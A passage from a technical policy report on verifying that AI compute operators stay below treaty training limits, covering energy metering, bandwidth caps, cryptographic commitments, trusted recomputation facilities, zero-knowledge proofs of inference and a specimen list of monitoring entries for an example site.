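Detecting training is a separate task from showing that hidden work stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Every operation uses energy, so metering energy gives an upper limit on the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that this limit is very loose because the energy per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format.

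An operator can exploit the variation by doing its declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is:

```
hidden operations = [declared operations × (highest − lowest cost)
                     + uncertainty about idle energy] ÷ cost of a hidden operation
```

Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up 42% of an A100's capacity, measured in 16-bit operations. Each of these operations could plausibly use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, while a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. The 1.09-picojoule range alone could conceal 8-bit work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 90% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about idle power raises this to 116%, which is possible because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

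This is a worst case, and no real schedule may reach it. The researchers did build one that hid 41%. More information lowers the ceiling:

| What the verifier knows or assumes, in addition to the row above | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 34% |
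| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the real model layers that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip never drops to its lowest idle power | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, which the verifier cannot yet measure reliably. Without the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the ceiling at about 100%.

Even 5.9% would be too much for the example site. At peak speed, 100,000 accelerators could do about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 5.9% of that is 1.9 × 10^26, nearly twice the threshold. The comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and gave no figure for a whole site. It still suggests that energy totals work best as support for other evidence, such as the records of declared work.

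### Limits on bandwidth between groups of chips

A large training run also needs fast connections. When several groups of accelerators train one model, they have to combine their weight updates regularly. For a trillion-weight model, one full set of updates is 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Answering customers' questions transfers far less data, because the inputs and outputs are mostly text.

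The verifier could measure the traffic between groups and treat a large volume as a sign of training. The instruments for this have to be inside the site. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the internal network, and that an operator can easily conceal the little that leaves the building.

The agreement could go further and limit the speed of the connections, so that the accelerators serving customers could not carry out a large run together. Inspectors would check the cables, and a device that both sides had examined would enforce the limit.

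Suppose the 60,000 accelerators work in groups of 100, with each group large enough to run the model. At the speeds assumed earlier, one group can process about 20,000 tokens, or roughly 100 kilobytes of text, per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would leave plenty of room for this, but sending 2 terabytes at that rate would take 23 days. In an ordinary training cluster, where each accelerator might have a connection of 50 gigabytes per second, the same group could send it in under half a second. A group working alone would need 79 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

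The right bandwidth limit depends on the service. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, and models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token need more because they produce text faster. If the limit had to be 10 megabytes per second, a full exchange would take just over two days. However, some newer training methods let groups work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, and compression can make each exchange smaller. The parties would therefore have to set the limit close to what the declared service needs and review it as methods improve.

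Reinforcement learning poses a more serious problem, because most of its computation may go into rollouts, the model's attempts at a task. Groups that generate rollouts don't need to communicate with one another. Each can send its text to a central cluster, much as it would send answers to customers. If generation takes 77% of the arithmetic, as in the earlier example, a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP could do 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in groups that comply with the bandwidth limit.

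The limit still makes this harder for the operator. The groups need updated weights as training proceeds, and a full copy would take 23 days to arrive at 1 megabyte per second. The operator could send smaller, compressed updates or let the groups use an older version of the model, but rollouts from an outdated model are generally less useful for training. The remaining 23% of the computation would need about 1,800 accelerators with fast connections for a year. To run it, the operator would have to break the limit, use a secret site, or hide the work within the declared run and account for it in that run's records.

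Rollouts look like ordinary answers, so measuring traffic volume would not reveal them. The verifier would need fingerprints of the traffic entering and leaving each group, and would have to recompute a sample to confirm that the text came from the declared model. It would also need to know where the text went, because a declared model can generate rollouts as well as answers. A bandwidth limit on its own is therefore a much better safeguard against conventional training than against reinforcement learning.

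## Checking signals without exposing secrets

Repeating one hour of the declared run requires loading the operator's trillion-weight model, its training code and that hour's data. A verifier that kept copies would have most of what the operator is taking 217 days to produce. The operator will therefore resist recomputation, and some physical measurements, unless it can answer the verifier's questions without handing over the underlying material.

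### What the operator has to protect

Baker and colleagues consider declaring which chips an operator owns much less sensitive than declaring how it uses them. A rival could use a data centre's location to plan an attack, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Records of how the chips are used contain weights and algorithms, which are valuable to anyone who obtains them.

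| Secret | What a rival would gain | Signals that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it | Checkpoints; snapshots of a chip's memory |
| Data mixture | The proportions of code, books, conversation and so on, which take expensive experiments to find | The training data in order of use, or a large sample of it |
| Architecture | The number, size and arrangement of the model's layers | Training code; checkpoints; traffic between accelerators |
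| Training methods | Settings and techniques it could copy at once | Code, settings and software versions; the rhythm of power use, which shows how long each step takes |
| Schedule | An estimate of when the next model will be ready | Job logs; dates of checkpoints; power readings |
| Spare capacity | An estimate of how much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis | Chip assignments; probes of idle accelerators; outage records |
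| Military use | Knowledge of which halls do government work, and how much | Job logs; destinations of network traffic; power readings for each hall |

Some of these leaks are easy to overlook. A verifier that knows a checkpoint takes ten bytes per weight can infer from a 10-terabyte file that the model has a trillion weights, even if the file is encrypted. The operator can add random data to disguise the size. The site also holds customers' prompts, which the operator may have promised to keep private.

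### Commitments opened only on challenge

The cheapest protection is to commit to all the records and show the verifier only a few:

1. The operator divides its records into pieces, such as one job log per hour, adds a random string to each piece and computes its fingerprint.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint its root.
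3. It sends the root to the verifier by an agreed time.
4. The verifier picks a piece at random.
5. The operator hands over that piece, its random string and the neighbouring fingerprints that lead from it to the root. With a million pieces, this takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.
6. The verifier recalculates the root and compares it with the one it received earlier.

The verifier has to trust only the hash function. The overhead is negligible, but the verifier sees everything in the piece it picks. That exposure is acceptable for job logs, since 18 hourly logs cover about 0.3% of a 217-day run. Sampling does not work for weights, because a single checkpoint contains the whole model. It protects a secret that is spread over many records, such as the schedule or the data mixture. To check the weights or the training code, the verifier needs a way to examine a record without keeping it.

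### Recomputation in a facility both sides trust

Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics to protect the secrets, too inefficient for large training runs. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts, he proposed that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster of computers instead. Baker and colleagues explain how both could trust it. For the example site, the procedure could be:

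1. The verifier supplies, installs and guards the computers, so that it can believe their results.
2. The operator controls the room around them. It allows no outside connection, may line the room with metal to block radio signals, and searches everyone who leaves.
3. The operator brings in the records that the verifier has selected, and the computers check them against the earlier commitments.
4. The verifier's staff repeat the training segment while the operator's staff supervise.
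5. The operator inspects the outgoing message, which should contain only an agreed answer such as "segment 14 matches". All storage devices stay in the room.

Each side relies on its own guards. Somebody could bribe a guard, but the operator already takes that risk in its own data centre. At $30,000 each, the 1,000 accelerators in the verification cluster would cost $30 million, about 1% of the price of the site's own accelerators. The main drawback is that this cluster needs a month to repeat 18 hourly segments. Secrecy also makes a failed check hard to prove to anyone who was not in the room.

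*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively proposes evaluation in isolated facilities as plan A, with zero-knowledge proofs as plan B if they mature and become the better choice.

### Confidential computing and guarantee hardware

Confidential computing aims to provide a similar locked room inside a chip. In the intended procedure, as Baker and colleagues describe it, both sides first read the checking program. They then encrypt their data so that only this program, running on specified hardware, can open it. The chip runs the program without revealing the data and signs the result with a secret key to show that it came from the approved program.

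Confidential computing causes little loss of speed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites 2.9% for an H100 handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% for one handling a single request. The UK AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

The parties in that pilot wanted to cooperate. Between rivals, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the secrecy of the signing key. The record so far is discouraging. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers can fix some faults with new firmware, but a hardware flaw usually lasts as long as the chip.

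The chip's location also matters. If the chip stays in the operator's building, the operator's secrets are fairly safe, but the operator has plenty of time to extract the signing key and forge results. The verifier would be relying on the chip to withstand tampering by the party with the strongest motive to break it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) judges protected hardware workable now for smaller models, but for the largest, engineers still have to extend the protection fully to the GPUs.

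A separate "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator might be easier to secure, because engineers could design it for this purpose alone. It would encrypt and authenticate the data coming from the accelerator, and wipe its own secrets if someone tried to open it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies the idea as needing research and development. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint, that specialised verification chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install. Their estimate may be pessimistic because they are proposing a rival approach.

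### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The verifier needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chip or a guard.

It may seem odd that a short proof can confirm a long calculation. A simple example is a check on the multiplication of two large tables of numbers, A and B, where r is a column of random numbers:

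```
claim:  A × B = C
check:  A × (B × r) = C × r
```

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, calculating A × B the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. The check takes 3 × 10^8, and a wrong C almost always fails it. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks and disguise the numbers so the verifier never sees the secret ones.

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that produces such proofs for a language model's answers, on 2 November 2026. The provider commits to the model's weights once and later attaches a proof to an answer. Anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the results for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token:

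| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, after which the commitment covers about 16 million requests |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| GPU time compared with ordinary software | About 72 times as much across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

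This is a large advance. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's technical report. Anthropic lists substantial limits. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with models that use part of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

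The software needs scrutiny as well. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, notes that FlashProve's developers proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but checked the fast programs that people would run only by testing. Anthropic itself does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the code match.

Song objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas real services use rounded decimals. The two versions sometimes give different answers, and then an honest provider cannot produce a proof. Because these failures depend on the model's hidden intermediate results, an attacker who asked enough questions could learn something from the pattern of failures. Song's alternative works with the model as it runs in practice, but it checks only a random sample of the calculation. With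 its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass. Proving an answer from a small model with 0.6 billion weights took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint.

At the example site, proving every answer from the 60,000 customer accelerators would take more than four million accelerators if the 72-fold ratio held. Proving one answer in 1,000 would take about 4,300, which is far more realistic. The operator would first commit to all its answers, and the verifier would then choose which ones the operator had to prove.

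Even perfect proofs would leave two gaps in the compute accounting. A proof shows that the operator has a valid calculation for an answer, but not which accelerators ran it. The declared model may also need less computation than its size suggests. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zero or otherwise structured to make the calculation trivial. An operator could claim the chip-hours of a large model, produce the answers with a fraction of them, and use the rest for a hidden run.

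Proofs of inference are still useful for rules about which models a company may offer. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require a company to prove, without revealing its weights or hardware, that it serves only approved models. According to a summary of *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is technically tractable and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. Companies might therefore develop the technology without a treaty.

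### Proofs of training are much further off

FlashProve proves inference, so it cannot show how much computation went into training a model. A proof of training also has to cover how each weight update was calculated, over thousands or millions of steps that depend on one another. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as orders of magnitude more complex to prove than inference.

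Published proof systems are still too slow for large training runs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. Even for a network that small, a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B would take over two years to prove. VeriLoRA, which handles a form of fine-tuning that requires relatively little computation, needs about 250 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a full training run takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, the 40,000 accelerators that carried out the declared run would need about 300,000 years to prove it.

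Liang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving something about the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the trainer cannot tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The method would suit a rule about what a model can do, but it cannot show that the declared run stayed within 3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the proof leaves out the training steps.

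Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the training itself, but only at randomly chosen points:

1. Before the run, the trainer commits to the architecture, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the accelerators compute fingerprints of selected intermediate results. A device that the auditor owns separately fingerprints the traffic between machines, so the trainer cannot simply invent a consistent set of records.
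3. Once the fingerprints are fixed, the auditor reveals which calculations it wants to check.
4. The trainer repeats them on its own accelerators and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers match the fingerprints and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of producing the proofs, mostly because the run has to be exactly repeatable. Storage looks manageable, since keeping the weights from the latest 100 steps would take 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights, or about 200 terabytes for the trillion-weight model.

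The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, models that use only part of their weights for each token, or traffic inside a machine. The preprint lists 13 open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, which would be mid-2029. An agreement signed before then should not depend on the design.

### Information barriers from warhead inspection

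Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, because the measurements that would show this also reveal how the warhead works. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes from the nuclear record that AI agreements will need inspection methods that protect privacy, and that developers must prepare them in advance.

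One solution is an information barrier, which examines the secret data and releases only an agreed answer. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two kinds of test that use such barriers. An attribute test measures agreed properties, such as the mass of plutonium and the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and shows "pass" or "fail" for each. A template test compares the object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

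An attribute test for the declared run could ask whether:

- its total is below 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- its starting weights came from the declared random seed
- the recomputed segments match within the agreed tolerance

The computers in the trusted facility would calculate the answers from the code, logs and checkpoints, and the verifier would see only the three results. Something forbidden may also have the required attributes, which is a weakness of this method. A fake warhead with the right plutonium would pass, and so would a run with the right total but prohibited training data, unless the parties had included a test for the data.

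A template test suits the 60,000 customer accelerators. The barrier would store reference recordings of permitted work and report whether later measurements match them. Digital files are even simpler to compare. If an approved model and the one in use have the same fingerprint, they are identical, so nobody has to look at the weights.

The check then depends on the template being genuine. For warheads, inspectors could visit a launch site unannounced and pick a missile at random. This works because a country that armed its missiles with fakes would weaken its own defences. Random selection is less reliable at a data centre, where the chosen "customer" accelerator might already be doing hidden training, so supervised recordings are safer.

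*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adds protection to the template method by placing a mask of unknown composition in the measurement. The inspectors can still compare the two objects but cannot work out the design of either. A secret filter applied to both current recordings might work similarly, but it would have to preserve the features that distinguish training from inference.

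Both sides must also trust the barrier. The operator fears that it will leak secrets, and the verifier fears that somebody has rigged it to show "pass". Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides vet, and close inspection of a random sample of the devices.

Even pass-or-fail answers can leak a secret if the verifier may ask any question. If the operator wants to hide the size of its model, the verifier could ask whether the model has more than a trillion weights, then more than two trillion, and so on. If each answer halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold. The agreement must therefore fix the questions in advance, as well as the form of the answers. It should also specify what happens when the equipment gives no result, because failures can leak information too.

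### What narrow reports reveal over time

Daley's article in War on the Rocks proposes a general requirement called filterability. The monitoring system must separate the compliance answer from everything else, and the operator must be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise from inspectors to ignore any secrets they see is not enough. An hourly feed of power readings to the verifier's office would fail this requirement, but a sealed device that analyses the readings and sends out one agreed answer might meet it. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this approach can work against a hostile state.

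Filterability can conflict with secret sampling. If the operator could immediately see which accelerators the verifier was examining, it could move hidden work to others. The operator could instead inspect the device's records after each monitoring period ends.

Daley also objects that, even with a perfect barrier, narrow reports accumulate and AI systems are good at finding patterns in them. After three years of reports, the verifier might know how often the laboratory starts a new model, how long it pauses between runs and how many accelerators are usually out of service. Satellite images, job advertisements and published papers would add more detail. The verifier could also keep the reports and analyse them later with better systems.

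Part of this exposure is unavoidable. The example rule requires operators to announce large runs in advance, so the verifier will learn when those runs start. Operators can still protect their smaller experiments, their spare capacity and the details of each run.

A fixed reporting format helps protect secrets and makes detection almost no harder. The operator would send a report of the same length on the same day each month, whatever had happened at the site. Song applies the same principle to proofs, whose size, arrival time and failures should not depend on secrets.

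Less frequent reports reveal less, but they delay the discovery of a violation. The whole site can reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A hidden run at full speed would be about a quarter complete when the next weekly report arrived, and could have finished two months before a quarterly one. Measurements should stay frequent enough to show the rhythm of training, so the device would take two readings a second but report only once a month.

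Delay has a similar drawback. Suppose the verifier sees the results 90 days late, and a hidden run on 8,000 accelerators takes a year. The run's unexplained work passes half the limit after about six months, so the verifier would find out after about nine months, in time to stop it. But if the operator used the whole site, the verifier would learn of the run about two and a half months after it ended. The operator still has to send its commitments on time, even when the results are delayed.

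The device could hide the exact figures by keeping a running total of unexplained chip-hours for the past 12 months and reporting only whether it exceeded a threshold. At the example site, a threshold of half the limit would be about 35 million chip-hours. The verifier would not see the total rising, so an operator could stay just below the threshold year after year. A longer accounting period would prevent this but give an honest operator less room for error.

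It would probably be best for the device to raise an alarm immediately if a large share of the site's work, perhaps 20% in one week, had no explanation, and to report smaller discrepancies only as a monthly pass or fail. An honest operator would rarely trigger the alarm, so the absence of an alarm would reveal little about the laboratory's work.

### Which signals are ready

Secrecy is easier to protect for some signals than for others. The table below assumes a state operator that might attack its own chips, but a national regulator supervising a company could accept confidential computing sooner. For classified military work, limiting the size of the hall may be more realistic than inspecting it. A separate hall with 3,900 accelerators at 40% utilisation could not reach half the threshold in a year.

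| Group | Signal | How the verifier could check it | What the operator would still reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable now with little exposure | Number of accelerators | Count them and compare serial numbers with delivery records | The site's capacity |
| | Advance declaration of a run | Compare it with a dated commitment | When large runs start |
| | Job logs | Open a few randomly chosen hours | Activity in those hours |
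| | Energy used by each hall | Read a sealed meter once a month | Average load |
| Checkable only with a trusted facility or hardware | Sampled training segments | Repeat them in the jointly guarded facility | Pass or fail |
| | Total FLOP of the declared run | Calculate it there from the logs, code and data | Whether it is within the declared total |
| | On-chip counters | Use protected hardware to sign and analyse them | Pass or fail |
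| | Supply current and power rhythm | Analyse them inside a device that both sides have vetted | Pass or fail |
| | Network traffic | Fingerprint it and recompute a sample in the facility | Pass or fail, and perhaps the volume of traffic |
| | Which model answered customers | Recompute a sample of answers in the facility | Pass or fail |
| Not yet checkable without exposure | A complete large training run, by mathematical proof alone | No practical method yet | Weights, data and methods, if the verifier examined the records directly |
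| | Whether generated text went to customers or into training | Trace where the text went | Customers' identities and prompts |
| | The nature of classified work | Examine the programs or record them as permitted work | Military use |

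## What each entry on the list must state

An instruction such as "read a sealed meter once a month" is too vague for the list, because two honest engineers could carry it out differently. One might put the meter where electricity enters the building, so that it also measures the power used for cooling, and the other might put it next to the accelerators. If the verifier complained that the first meter could not separate the accelerators' power use from that of the cooling, the operator could fairly reply that it had followed the instruction.

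### Fourteen fields

Each entry has to settle every choice that could change what the verifier learns. Fourteen fields cover most of them:

| Field | What the parties write down | The quarrel it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The part of the rule that the signal bears on | The operator says the verifier is collecting data it does not need |
| Quantity and unit | For example hardware FLOP, chip-hours or megawatt-hours | Each side counts something different |
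| Point of measurement | The cable, network link or program that supplies the reading | The meter works but misses part of the hall |
| Sampling rate and resolution | How often to measure, over what averaging time and how precisely | The operator sends averages that hide a one-second cycle |
| Format and decoding information | The meaning of each column, code and abbreviation | The verifier has the file but cannot interpret it |
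| Clock | Whose time applies, and how accurate it must be | A job appears to run before it started |
| Instrument owner | Who supplies, installs and repairs the device | Each side suspects the other of rigging it |
| Calibration | The permitted error, and who tests for it | Each side blames a discrepancy on the other's equipment |
| Custody | Who holds the data at each stage | Two copies differ and nobody can show which is genuine |
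| Retention | How long the underlying data must last | The operator deletes evidence before the verifier asks for it |
| Who sees what | The recipients, and the detail that each receives | A trade secret reaches someone who had no need of it |
| Permitted gaps | How much may be missing, and how missing hours count | The verifier takes an ordinary outage for concealment |
| Trigger value | The reading at which the verifier may ask questions | The operator calls every question harassment |
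| Fallback | What replaces the signal if it fails | Work continues unmonitored while the parties argue |

The claim limits what the other fields can require, much as START's physical quantities limited which missile parameters a country had to explain. If a power entry is meant to check for large training runs in the customer halls, both sides can work out how sensitive the meter has to be, and the operator can object to any request for more detailed readings.

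Decoding information is easy to neglect because the people who keep a record already know what it means. For example, the University of Chicago's page *Value Delivered* says that the accounting software on a university computing cluster records that a job used a GPU but not which model. The university can therefore only estimate what its 810,100 GPU-hours would have cost to rent. An auditor could likewise only estimate the FLOP, since Nvidia's older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed.

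Clocks need care because they drift and because the operator can set its own clock to any time it likes. A cheap electronic clock can drift by 20 parts in a million, or about 52 seconds a month. A large site starts and stops thousands of jobs, so uncorrected drift would produce many meaningless mismatches between the job log and the power readings, and the operator could blame a real mismatch on the clock. To guard against false clock settings, the verifier could issue a fresh random number every hour for the operator to include in that hour's file. The operator cannot have finished the file before receiving the number, and a fingerprint of the file, sent promptly to the verifier, shows that the operator did not write it much later.

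The permitted calibration error depends on the size of the run the verifier is looking for. Suppose the 60,000 customer accelerators occupy six halls of 10,000, and each hall draws about 10 megawatts. A meter error of 0.5% then equals the power draw of 50 accelerators per hall, or 300 in total. An error of 5% equals the draw of 3,000 accelerators, not far below the 3,950 that could do half the threshold's arithmetic in a year. If a meter always reads low, measuring for longer does not reduce the error.

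Gaps in the records can use up the same margin. If the meters in the customer halls could be off for 24 hours a month without consequence, the accelerators there could run 17 million unobserved chip-hours a year, about half of the 35 million needed to reach half the threshold. Four hours a month would allow 2.9 million. The safest rule is to count every missing hour as unexplained unless another signal covers it, so that an operator gains nothing by timing its outages.

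Drafters cannot simply copy trigger values from experiments. Kimpson's program for supply current raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single accelerator. At that rate, 600 accelerators would raise about 50,000 false alarms a month. A usable trigger would have to require unusual activity for much longer, or on several servers at once. The parties would need to measure its false-alarm rate on permitted work. A trigger should entitle the verifier only to ask questions, not to declare a violation.

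The fallback for a missing signal should be at least as unwelcome to the operator as the signal itself. An operator with something to hide would want a meter to break if the only result were less monitoring. Giving inspectors access to more of the job log when a meter breaks would give the operator a reason to keep a spare meter.

### A specimen list for the example site

The eight entries below are for the site with 100,000 accelerators. The numbers are illustrative, and the parties would need to test them before adopting any.

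| Entry | Claim tested | What the verifier receives | How often | What triggers questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip inventory | Chip count | Type, serial number and rack position of every accelerator, with access to count them | Every 90 days | An unlisted accelerator, or a missing one with no record of its transfer or destruction |
| 2. Run declaration | Run size | Maximum FLOP, number of accelerators and planned dates, with a fingerprint of the code, settings and random seed | 30 days before the run | Work on the run before the declared start, or a total above the declared maximum |
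| 3. Checkpoint commitments | Run identity | A fingerprint of each checkpoint | Hourly | Two consecutive fingerprints missing or late |
| 4. Job log | Run size and hidden use | A daily fingerprint of the log, and randomly chosen hours in full | Daily | More than 1% of a week's chip-hours with no matching job |
| 5. Supply current | Hidden use | Pass or fail for a secret sample of 75 servers | Monthly | An hour of unrecognised work on two or more servers |
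| 6. Facility power | Hidden use | Energy used by each customer hall, and pass or fail on the rhythm of training | Monthly | A training rhythm that lasts for a day |
| 7. Traffic commitments | Run identity and hidden use | Timestamped fingerprints of all traffic entering or leaving each hall | Every minute | Traffic that the operator cannot match to declared work |
| 8. Recomputation samples | Run identity and hidden use | Pass or fail on one hour of the declared run and a sample of customer answers | Weekly | A difference larger than the agreed tolerance |

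Only the inventory has any bearing on secret sites.

The weekly sample in entry 8 suits the verification cluster described earlier, which takes 40 hours to repeat one hour of the run. Over 217 days, the cluster would check 31 segments. If a sixth of all segments were false, the sample would have a 99.6% chance of including at least one of them.

Entry 5 is harder to get right, because an operator who could see the current probes would keep hidden work off the accelerators they measure. The inspectors could instead fit identical sealed boxes to all 7,500 servers in the customer halls, assuming eight accelerators per server, and put working recorders in only 75. A hidden run on 8,000 accelerators would occupy at least 1,000 servers. If the operator could not tell the boxes apart, the chance of the run avoiding every working recorder would be less than one in 10,000. The operator would want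 to open some boxes afterwards to confirm that they had recorded only what the parties had agreed.

### Two entries in full

The same 14 fields require quite different terms for the job log and the power meters, because the operator produces the log and the verifier owns the meters. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Field | Entry 4: job log | Entry 6: facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The declared run stays within 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and too few chip-hours remain for an undeclared run above 10^26 | No large training run takes place in the six customer halls |
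| Quantity and unit | Chip-hours for each job | Power in kilowatts; energy in megawatt-hours |
| Point of measurement | The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to accelerators | Every cable feeding the accelerators in a hall, after any batteries and excluding the cooling |
| Sampling rate and resolution | Every start, stop, failure and reassignment, to the nearest second | Two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, to the nearest kilowatt |
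| Format and decoding information | One file an hour, with each accelerator's type and serial number; a written definition of every column and job code; a sample file before the agreement takes effect | Time, cable number and kilowatts; the meter's filter settings and conversion factors |
| Clock | The site's clock, with the verifier's latest random number in every file | The meter's own clock, corrected daily to within a tenth of a second |
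| Instrument owner | The operator | The verifier, after the operator has vetted the design |
| Calibration | Four times a year, the verifier picks 100 accelerators and watches them run a known job, then compares the log with what it saw | Error below 0.5%; both sides test the meter when they install it and once a year afterwards |
| Custody | The operator keeps the files and sends one fingerprint covering the day's 24 files by 01:00 | Readings stay in a recorder on the site that opens only with keys from both sides |
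| Retention | Two years after the run ends, or until any dispute closes | Two years |
| Who sees what | Inspectors see 18 randomly chosen hours per run; computers in the jointly guarded facility add up the rest and release only pass or fail | The verifier sees monthly energy and pass or fail; both sides may examine the readings if there is a dispute |
| Permitted gaps | Two hours a month; all missing hours count as unexplained | Four hours a month for each hall; missing hours count as unexplained unless another entry covers them |
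| Trigger value | More than 1% of a week's chip-hours with no matching job, or any file that does not match its fingerprint | A training rhythm detected over a full day |
| Fallback | The operator rebuilds the file from the servers' own records within seven days, and the verifier may examine all of it | A spare meter takes over; if both fail, inspectors may read that hall's job log for every missing hour |

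The job log needs a calibration test, even though it is not an instrument in the usual sense, because an ordinary software fault can make the scheduler record work incorrectly. Running a known job is a simple way to check for this. The test cannot show that the operator logs everything honestly at other times, so the verifier also has to compare the log with the power, current and traffic signals.

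The day-long trigger for power keeps false alarms manageable. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a day's readings gave a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, so an honest operator with six halls could expect about two inquiries a year. But a hidden run on 8,000 accelerators spread evenly over the six halls would be only about 13% of each hall's load. The simulations did not test a share that small, so the parties should not rely on entry 6 alone.

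Two years of power readings take little storage. At 12 bytes a reading, one cable produces about 760 megabytes a year. Keeping hourly checkpoints for two years would take 52 petabytes, so entry 3 would need different terms.

### A proposed log for AI companies

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a comparable log for companies that promise to slow their AI research. Their rule would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps to make AI more capable. Each company would keep a database of all its GPU-hours, with the type of GPU, the time window and the following details:

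| Workload | Who is responsible | Model and data | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started |
| Answers for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model and number of tokens; the transcript, unless the customer has a no-retention agreement | Whether the output feeds into training |
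| Internal use of models | The access key | The same | Whether the output feeds into training; any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | The same, where the monitored input allows retention | The work that it monitors |

The column of links would be useful in entry 4 of the specimen because it would record whether generated text went into training, which an ordinary job log might not show. An operator could still answer falsely, but only by making a specific claim that an auditor could test.

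The company then converts hours on different GPUs into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff classify the work, and the company estimates how much of its equipment was idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks. In their example, 64% of a company's computing goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The company would also publish its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

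Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects from the "non-capabilities" category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each one used. If a tenth of the computing in that category went to capabilities work, the sample would have a 96% chance of including some of it. The auditor would still have to recognise it from the description. Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary is hard to define precisely, and they list misclassification among the attacks that worry them most. A rule based on FLOP also leads to disputes about what to count, but it doesn't require an auditor to judge what the research was for.

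Outside computing is another of their main worries, because a company could keep an accurate log of its own GPUs and do the restricted work on someone else's. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) also separates checking the computing that an auditor can see from ruling out hidden computing. A better log helps mainly with the first, and the second needs something like the chip inventory in entry 1.

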